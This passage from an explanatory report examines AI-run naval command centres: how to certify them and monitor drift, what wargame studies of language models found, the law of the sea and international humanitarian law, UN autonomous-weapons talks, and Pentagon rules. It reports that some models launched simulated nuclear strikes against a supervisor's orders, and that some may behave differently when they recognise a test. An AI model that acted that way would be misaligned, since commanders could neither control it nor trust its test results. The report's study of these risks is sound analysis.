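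Many of these methods come from preprints, and Richard and colleagues say they have not been validated in command and control. Separate claims about planning, identification and supply would not support a claim about a whole command centre, because combining the agents could create new faults. A navy that wanted an AI-run centre would need evidence about the whole system, including its officers.

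### Approval with an end date and an owner

Because an agent can change in service, Richard and colleagues argue that approving it should be a continuing decision. The approval would expire under conditions set in advance, such as a date, a new model, the arrival of another agent or a measured change in behaviour. Aviation and nuclear power already have procedures for reopening an approval, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers agree a limited range of changes in advance.

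A navy could check a fielded system for changes by keeping a frozen copy of the version it certified, periodically giving both the same sample of live inputs, and comparing their responses. A growing difference would show that the fielded system behaved less and less like the version the testers examined. A person would have to judge the change, because it might be harmless, or even an improvement if the system had learned something true about the enemy.

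A named person or office needs to be responsible for the uncertainty that testing leaves. They would need the power to restrict or withdraw the system, and preferably have no stake in keeping it running. Otherwise, the system's approval might expire in the middle of a campaign and busy staff would simply renew it.

Nobody yet knows how much change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, the system will constantly be out of use for review. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can instead miss a slow decline, because the baseline shifts with it. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing such a monitor with a fixed reference.

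Withdrawing approval may not undo an error that has already spread. If an agent wrongly records a merchant ship as a frigate and three other agents use that record in their plans, deleting the original leaves their copies and plans in place. To correct them, the navy would need a log of which decisions depended on which records, and it would have to finish before anybody acted on the plans.

American purchasing rules only partly support this kind of continuing approval. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (June 2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for acquiring software. They took an imaginary AI targeting system and an ordinary flight-planning program through the procedure's planning phase, then rated how clearly the rules and related guidance dealt with five concerns.

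Testing received the top rating, "explicit", but only because supplementary guidance on AI was counted. Human oversight, data, cybersecurity and management after delivery were rated "partial". The Pentagon has published many principles about human oversight, but the pathway has no dedicated document for it and doesn't require an oversight plan. The pathway also has no fixed check, before the main development phase begins, that people will have the technical means to override the system.

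Lugo and Davis also found that the pathway has no clear triggers for retraining or reauthorising a model. A programme office could therefore treat a major change to a model as a routine software update. They recommend a branch of the pathway for AI, with required documents that set these triggers and explain how people will oversee the system.

One analyst assigned all the ratings, and the programme was imaginary, so the findings don't show that any real system lacks proper oversight. A conscientious office can write an oversight plan without being told to, but the navy would then depend on each office knowing that it should.

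### What language models do when given military decisions

Researchers have also tested language models in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of eight fictional nations. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without an obvious pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose serious violence or a nuclear attack.

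The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

Those models are now old, but in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 newer ones. Fujimoto and Benz report that better reasoning didn't remove the risk, and that some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Disobeying orders matters more for an AI-run command centre than a general tendency to escalate, because strategic oversight depends on the system staying within its limits.

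In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied which targets models choose in 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with LLaMA-3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5. In each run, one model played all six nations for 14 turns. Every turn, each nation could choose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which have both military and civilian functions.

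Drinkall compared the harm by giving each civilian and dual-use target a casualty score based on past attacks. A bridge scored 5 and a hospital 210.

| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Strikes on civilian targets per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
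| Average casualty score per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty score per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The casualty scores, which cover only civilian and dual-use strikes, rose during the simulations for all three models. This suggests that a short test could miss behaviour that appears later in a crisis. The choice of model also mattered, but with only 30 runs per model, the difference in the number of civilian strikes was statistically clear only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

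In each run, six nations could each take three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. A player choosing at random would pick a civilian target about 42 times, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But the list named these targets openly, so choosing a hospital wasn't a misidentification like the one aboard Vincennes, and a navy couldn't accept even one such order per campaign.

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and more than 300 turns.

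Accounts of the main result differ on what the models did in 95% of cases. King's College London's own summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), says the models escalated by threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, and that models launched strategic strikes three times. Threatening to use a weapon is very different from using it, so the 95% figure means little without a description of what it counts.

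Import AI (2026), a newsletter, says the models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than humans in the same scenarios. But in the design it quotes, all 21 games were between models. Payne also began with a nuclear crisis between national leaders, whose decisions are very different from those a fleet headquarters makes.

### Do simulated wars tell a navy anything?

Critics can argue that these results depend too much on how researchers set up the game. Drinkall acknowledges that offering 15 strikes among 30 actions may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, and he left out the random events and uncertain information that matter in a real war. A real staff would also include lawyers and officers who could object to a plan.

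Drinkall cites the scholar Emery's suggestion that abstract, computer-assisted wargames make human players more likely to escalate because the games hide the suffering it would cause. If so, some of what looks like a fault in the models may come from the game format.

Wording can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* investigates whether a model shows more restraint when prompted in a language such as Japanese, and notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English. Models may also respond to signs of testing, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

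These are good reasons not to treat the numbers as forecasts. Gemini-2.5 attacked a civilian target in a sixth of Drinkall's runs, but that doesn't mean a navy's AI would do so in a sixth of campaigns. Developers have replaced the models he used, and a military version would probably have extra training and software limits.

But sensitivity to wording is also a problem in deployment, because officers at sea would write instructions under pressure and phrase them differently. If a change of wording can alter how readily a model uses force, testers need to find out which changes do so. And if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence than they appear. The objection also only partly undermines Drinkall's comparison, since all three models received the same scenarios and list of actions and still behaved differently.

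Newer studies are trying to provide the missing human comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) uses simulations designed to train people, and gives models the same briefings and options as the human participants. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the choices of eight models in a dispute over Greenland with the behaviour of governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. These comparisons would show whether the models are unusually aggressive or whether the scenarios would lead anyone to escalate. But a model that behaves like people isn't necessarily safe, because governments have sometimes handled such disputes badly.

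A navy could learn more by testing its own system in the same way. It could give experienced officers and the AI identical briefings, vary the wording, let the exercise run for days and include the software limits it planned to use at sea. The results would be evidence for claims about how a particular system performs in a particular job, which is the kind of claim Richard and colleagues think testing can support.

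## Does international law require a human in command?

No treaty states outright that a human must command a fleet, but two bodies of law assume that people are in charge. The law of the sea requires every warship to have an officer and a crew, and the law of armed conflict places duties on whoever plans an attack. An AI command system could therefore be unlawful to use even if it passed every test a navy set. The diplomats who drafted these rules didn't have to consider how much of their work officers could leave to software.

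### What makes a ship a warship

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a warship belongs to a state's armed forces and carries external marks of its nationality. It must be "under the command of" a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list, and "manned by a crew" under regular armed forces discipline. The San Remo Manual (1994), an unofficial restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval officers, defines a warship in nearly the same words. The Newport Manual (2023), a later restatement, starts from the same definition.

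The definition grew out of efforts to end privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade. The Paris Declaration abolished the practice in 1856. In 1907, a Hague convention allowed navies to convert merchant ships into warships only if each had a commissioned commander and a crew under military discipline. These rules were meant to limit violence at sea to people whom a state controlled and could punish.

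Warship status gives a ship immunity. No foreign navy may board or arrest it on the high seas, and if it ignores a coastal state's laws, that state can do little more than order it out of territorial waters. Under the traditional rule, warships are also the only ships that may attack the enemy in wartime, or search and capture merchant vessels.

A navy whose vessel failed the Article 29 test would mainly risk losing the right to use it for fighting. The vessel wouldn't necessarily lose its immunity, because the convention gives the same protection on the high seas to other ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", although it had no crew, and China returned it five days later.

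### Can the officer and crew be ashore?

Article 29 doesn't specify where the officer and crew must be. Command is a legal relationship, and admirals have long exercised it from shore. An officer who can steer a vessel and fire its weapons from a distant console may control it about as fully as a captain on the bridge, and a court martial can try either. If the article's purpose is to keep naval force under the control of people who answer to a state, a remote crew seems to serve it.

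The opposing reading relies on ordinary language, in which a ship "manned by a crew" has people on it. Other parts of the convention seem to assume this too. For example, states must require a ship's master to help people in danger at sea, as long as this doesn't seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers. A remote crew also can't do everything that sailors on board can. *The Future Of Maritime Interactions In The Age of AI* raises the problem of fires, flooding and battle damage on a ship with nobody aboard. Some analysts respond that navies should treat uncrewed ships as cheap and expendable.

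An expendable vessel might be better classed as a weapon. Ukraine has attacked Russian warships with explosive uncrewed boats since 2022, and it doesn't need to call each boat a warship, just as a navy doesn't need to call a torpedo one. The lawful attacker is the force that launched the boat. Classing a vessel as a weapon works well for a boat on a one-way trip, but is much less natural for a large vessel that patrols for weeks, stops merchant ships, fires missiles and comes home.

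For vessels like that, the case for remote command seems stronger, because the text can be read to allow it and it fits the rule's purpose. But this depends on the people ashore doing what an officer and crew would do on board.

### When software does the crew's work

Article 29 covers ships, not the headquarters that command them. A crewed destroyer taking orders from an AI-run fleet headquarters would still be a warship, since it would have its own captain and sailors. The status of an uncrewed vessel is less clear if its only officer and crew are the people in the centre.

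If a captain ashore sets aims for 40 uncrewed vessels, an AI directs them, and four technicians watch the software, the captain arguably commands all 40. She holds the authority, sets the limits and can recall any vessel, much as an admiral does under command by negation.

The crew requirement is harder to meet. Software does the navigating, identifying and firing, and no navy can place software under military discipline. The technicians are under discipline, but it would be odd to call them the crew of 40 ships that they don't sail. A navy could reply that automation has been shrinking crews for decades and that the convention sets no minimum crew size.

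Whether a vessel counts as a warship probably can't depend on the size of its crew. A better test would be whether the crew could take over navigation and weapons in time to make a difference. However, four technicians might manage this on a quiet patrol and fail in a missile attack, and it would make little sense for a ship to lose its warship status when fighting starts. States could settle the question by agreement or by consistent practice. Until they do, an enemy or a neutral state could reasonably argue that a vessel run mainly by AI had no right to capture a merchant ship.

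### Who plans an attack that software chooses?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies whatever the ship's status. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take steps to check the target and reduce harm to civilians.

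Suppose a fleet plans to attack a tanker unloading fuel at an enemy naval pier. The fuel may make the tanker a military objective, but the planners must find out whether civilian dockers are nearby. They must weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military advantage of depriving the enemy of this fuel, and consider whether attacking at night would kill fewer civilians.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack.

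The detailed rules in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I cover attacks from the sea on targets ashore. For fighting at sea, the article sets a looser duty to take "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual partly fills this gap with a fuller list of precautions for those who "plan, decide upon or execute" an attack. The United States isn't a party to the Protocol, but the basic rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions also bind states as customary law.

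Some lawyers and governments argue that these rules demand human judgment on each attack. Their strongest argument is proportionality. A tanker's importance depends on how much fuel the enemy has left and what the fleet intends to do next, and both can change within hours. An officer can't weigh the loss of a particular tanker before anyone has thought of attacking it. Humanitarian law also imposes its obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", according to the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

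The reply is that people can exercise their judgment in advance, over a class of attacks. Naval mines have worked this way for more than a century. Nobody decides which ship will set off a contact mine, yet a Hague convention of 1907 regulates these mines instead of banning them. A floating mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and a moored mine must do so as soon as it breaks loose. An Aegis doctrine statement is also a judgment about a class of contacts. An "attack" also doesn't have to mean a single shot. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it would judge military advantage from the attack as a whole.

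This reply is convincing if the class is narrow. An officer might authorise an AI to attack enemy missile boats in a particular area for six hours, after checking that fishing boats have left. She knows roughly what the AI may hit and can estimate the danger to civilians. If she instead tells it to "regain control of the strait within two weeks", she cannot tell whether it will attack patrol boats, a radar station or the tanker at the pier. Because she has chosen only the aim and left the software to plan the attacks, it is hard to identify anybody who made the assessments that Article 57 requires.

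Strategic oversight alone seems insufficient for attacks on land, unless the limits it sets are tight enough to amount to a judgment about each kind of attack. The rule for fighting at sea is looser but still requires reasonable precautions.

The nature of the targets also helps a navy. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and monitors respect for this law, wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as warships, tanks and military radars. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A system that still had the bus on its target list would attack civilians, whereas a warship remains a military objective for as long as it is in service.

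Much of naval war involves ships whose status as targets depends on how they are used. A merchant vessel can become a target by carrying troops or helping enemy intelligence, and may stop being one when it unloads. Ports and fuel depots can serve civilians as well as the military. A rule that confined the AI to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, would leave these harder decisions to people, and they are the decisions for which a fleet headquarters most needs lawyers.

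Legal duties continue after an attack is ordered. Under Article 57, an attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. If an AI receives a report of children at a target and no person reads it, the state could hardly defend itself by saying that no human knew. A navy would have to build the AI to recognise such reports and halt the attack. The Second Geneva Convention also requires the parties to take all possible measures to search for the shipwrecked and wounded after each engagement. An AI told only to win the next engagement might send every nearby vessel away from the survivors.

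### Does command software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons before they use them. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States don't have to publish the results of these reviews.

Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, so it may apply to command software even though such software is not obviously a weapon. Navies don't send radios or charts for legal review, and if anything that influenced an attack were a means of warfare, they would have to review spreadsheets too. But methods are the ways in which armed forces use their weapons, and a system that selects targets, assigns missiles to them and sends the orders largely determines how a fleet fights, even if every missile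 has already passed its own review.

A weapons review could reasonably cover only some of the system's functions. Software that routes supply ships could be left out, while software that identifies, ranks or assigns targets should be included. Software that merges sensor reports is a harder case, but leaving it out would be risky if officers will rely on its labels when they decide to fire. States haven't agreed on any such division.

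Like test results, a legal review could go out of date if an agent's memory changes in service. The *Rolling text* recommends a further review whenever a modification significantly affects how a system identifies, selects or engages targets. That covers software updates but may not cover gradual changes in memory.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The only global negotiations that bear directly on these questions are about autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal meetings began in 2014. In 2023, the treaty's members told a group of governmental experts to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

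For years, many participants used "meaningful human control". The group later adopted "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues see this change as part of a debate that has not settled on a definition. They object to the older phrase because they think it assumes that people will micromanage machines. The newer one at least allows the amount of control to vary. An officer might need to closely examine a strike on a port, but could authorise defence against missiles in advance.

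The phrase would mean little without the measures that the December 2025 draft attached to it:

- A human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- Users limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the system in time, or it can disable itself.

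The third measure would be the most difficult for an AI-run command centre, which is useful largely because it can revise the mission.

The United States objected to the phrase in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its arguments that the term is new, that humanitarian law doesn't require it and that states interpret such terms differently. American diplomats wanted the text to set out existing legal duties in detail instead. They had a point about vagueness, since two governments could both promise "appropriate" control and run very different command centres. But detailed rules would help only if governments agreed to them, and several of the details were later removed from the text.

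Russia also accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. China called for a mandate that all sides could accept. Hepworth and colleagues note that China publicly supported a ban in 2018, but they consider the criteria it used to define the banned weapons implausible. Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol to begin at once.

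Turkey came closest to defending the view that humans can exercise their judgment in advance. On the expert group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the text shouldn't require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The delegate would accept autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. Another delegation insisted on keeping human control in the text, partly because human control helps to establish who would be legally responsible for a war crime.

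The group adopted its report by consensus in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgment and restricts systems that can't comply with the law. But Russia, the United States and others secured changes that removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing traceability would matter a great deal for a command system because investigators may need to find out which record or agent led to an order.

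### What the Review Conference decided

Support for negotiating a treaty grew quickly during 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted over 40 states in favour at the start of the CCW group's March session and over 70 by the end. By September there were 76, including 70 of the CCW's members, a majority. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a rule.

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the Review Conference in Geneva that November to open negotiations, but the proposal failed. On 21 November, members agreed instead to spend two more years developing a possible instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that opposed binding commitments,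 and reports that Russia's procedural objections had forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol. Its new mandate covers both the content of the instrument and its legal nature, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported negotiations the month before. Both descriptions are fair, because the members have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, but none has accepted a new legal duty, and the three states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028.

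### Do the talks reach a command centre?

The draft texts on lethal autonomous weapons mostly don't cover command centres. The December 2025 draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. An earlier draft, from July 2024, expressly excluded "autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". That passage appears in *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) by Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews.

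Whether an AI-run centre falls within the December description would depend on what it was connected to.

| Arrangement | Would the description cover it? |
|---|---|
| AI recommends a target and an officer orders the attack | No, because a person intervenes |
| AI orders a crewed ship to attack and the crew fires | Probably not, because the crew carries out the engagement |
| AI sends an uncrewed vessel a target and the vessel fires with no person involved | Probably, if the AI and the vessel count as one integrated system |
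| AI plans the campaign but controls no weapons | No |

Whether the third arrangement fits the characterisation depends on the phrase "functionally integrated". A government could argue that its command software and armed vessels are separate products that exchange messages. The chair's explanation on the final day makes that argument harder. He told delegates that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function, and that a system falls within it if people specify only a category of targets and the system decides which objects to attack. If the software and vessels can together find and attack ships without anyone intervening, splitting them into two contracts shouldn't change whether they fall within the characterisation.

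The second arrangement leaves a more serious gap, because a crew could fire on an AI's orders with no means of checking the target. The 2024 draft partly closed this gap by covering weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed that wording as protection against loopholes, but the December 2025 draft omits it.

The talks could still affect command centres through their rules on who gives the orders. The December draft requires states to operate autonomous weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control". An AI that issued most of a fleet's orders would be part of that chain, whether or not it counted as a weapon. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that such chains "will and must always be human". If a binding protocol adopted that position, an AI could still draft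 orders to autonomous weapons, but a person would have to issue them.

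## What do defence ministries' own rules require?

Officers have to follow their ministry's rules on military AI, whatever diplomats agree in 2028. No published American, British or NATO rule forbids an AI-run command centre. The American rules are the most detailed, but they concentrate on weapons, so software that only issues orders may not get the strictest review. British and NATO rules cover more kinds of software, but in vaguer terms. China has published diplomatic positions, which don't set rules for its officers.

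### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs how the armed forces develop, test and use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Under the directive, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but not a general class, such as every ship of a certain model. A drone boat is semi-autonomous if an officer sends it after three missile boats on her radar, but autonomous if she tells it to sink any missile boats it finds.

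Semi-autonomous weapons may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected targets and time the shot, as long as an operator decides what to attack.

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators of either kind of weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers the weapon's design, so a weapon can comply even if a hurried officer exercises very little judgment. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Flexibility is reasonable because a crew with 22 seconds to launch an interceptor can't deliberate like a staff with six hours, but the lack of a definition also leaves the Pentagon to decide whether its own weapons comply.

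Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must finish an engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources, which would be difficult with a system built on language models.

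### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These weapons need approval again before the armed forces field them, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. The naval examples below are illustrations, not official classifications.

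| Kind of weapon | Naval example | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile that homes in on a ship an officer chose | No |
| Supervised defence of a crewed ship or base against urgent or mass attack | Aegis firing automatically at incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed craft | A gun protecting a drone boat from other drones | No |
| Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that disables a drone | No |
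| Other autonomous weapons | A drone boat that finds and attacks enemy ships | Yes, twice |

The exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on testing, training and human judgment. The defensive exemptions also apply only when the weapons target equipment, not people as such.

The exemption for crewed ships includes "networked defense". A single AI system could therefore use missiles from several ships to protect the whole group without going through senior review, provided operators supervised it and could stop it. The exemption wouldn't cover an AI that then attacked the port the incoming missiles came from. Regional commanders must make sure that nobody, without approval, uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

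A weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This rule is useful for AI, but it depends on someone noticing the change. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is in practice, because they have no known results to judge it by. Human Rights Watch (2023) quoted a 2019 report by congressional researchers, who knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review created in 2012. Asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he couldn't comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed approval, or perhaps the reviews were secret. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that advocates and experts thought the 2023 version clarified the procedure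 but imposed no major new limits.

### Why command software may fall outside the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Planning software in a fleet headquarters carries no warhead and launches no weapons, so the Pentagon could reasonably treat it as excluded.

Suppose such software identifies a merchant ship as an enemy supply vessel and orders a crewed destroyer to attack it. A sailor enters the target and fires. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator, at least formally, selected its target. The three senior officials would have no reason to review the missile, and might never review the software that chose the target.

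A lawyer could argue the opposite from the same text. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. If the AI identified the merchant ship and the sailor only copied its coordinates, arguably no operator selected the target. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", and that definition includes the related equipment a weapon needs to function, which could include command software.

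This argument is much stronger if the AI sends targets straight to an armed uncrewed vessel, because no person selects the individual target and the directive expressly covers an ordinary weapon modified to make it autonomous. The crewed destroyer remains the difficult case because its crew might know enough to refuse a bad order, or might have only a track number and an instruction to fire.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes an update. One useful update would treat software that chooses targets as part of the weapon system, unless a person with independent information makes the final selection.

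Some American rules would still apply to command software. The directive reproduces five ethical principles that the defense secretary adopted in 2020 for the department's AI. These principles say that personnel remain responsible for how they use AI and must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But they don't require three named officials to approve a command system before a fleet uses it.

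### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has begun planning for a larger AI role in choosing targets. In April 2026 it approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure the US armed forces use to decide what to fire at. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg News obtained and described it that June.

A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human starts an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In command-centre terms, the officer would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

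This chapter forecasts what the armed forces may need but doesn't authorise anyone to build it. Doctrine guides commanders and doesn't remove the need for the approvals in Directive 3000.09. But doctrine applies more directly to a command centre than the directive does, because targeting is a headquarters' job.

The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Under an appendix, commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for following the law of war. A commander could therefore be responsible for the timing of an attack that an AI started. That is fair if the commander set narrow limits and could stop the attack, but less fair if the commander first learned of it from a log.

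The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. Both claims can be true of current practice even if the doctrine describes a different future. What the first claim covers depends on which decisions count as "critical". For example, moving a frigate away from a convoy might look routine but leave the convoy exposed if a submarine arrives. The statement to Bloomberg also isn't a rule, so an officer who took people out of the loop wouldn't be disobeying it.

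Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining what to hit, the AP reported. He added that people would need to be confident that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

### The June memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), also requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It rescinds the previous national security memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance.

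The deadline for the directive was 3 September. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published an update by early December. It may have issued one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Under the memorandum, an update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", defined as a succession of individuals who exercise authority. On that definition, an AI can draft or transmit an order but can't be part of the chain of command, so the commander whose authority the order carries must be a person.

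AI systems must also be "controllable". The memorandum defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An AI-run centre could meet that standard without anyone approving its orders beforehand, if officers could watch the results and step in. The definition doesn't specify how quickly officers must be able to act, though corrective action is of little use once a missile has been launched.

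Trump also ordered a separate policy on AI in national security systems, with the same deadline. Under American law, these include systems for commanding military forces, so the policy could apply to command software that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. The policy may matter more than the weapons directive for a navy interested in an AI-run centre.

### May a supplier set limits?

Navies would probably buy much of the AI for a command centre from private companies, which may have their own rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spent most of 2026 in court with the Pentagon over such rules.

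The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's court petition, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

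Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. Thayer (2026) makes the practical case for Hegseth's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. Thayer argues that a supplier of essential AI makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

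The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing procedures. Hegseth instead designated the company a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

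Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and the courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one, calling the government's record "slim" and holding that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design to prevent uses the department considered necessary and authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront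 enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

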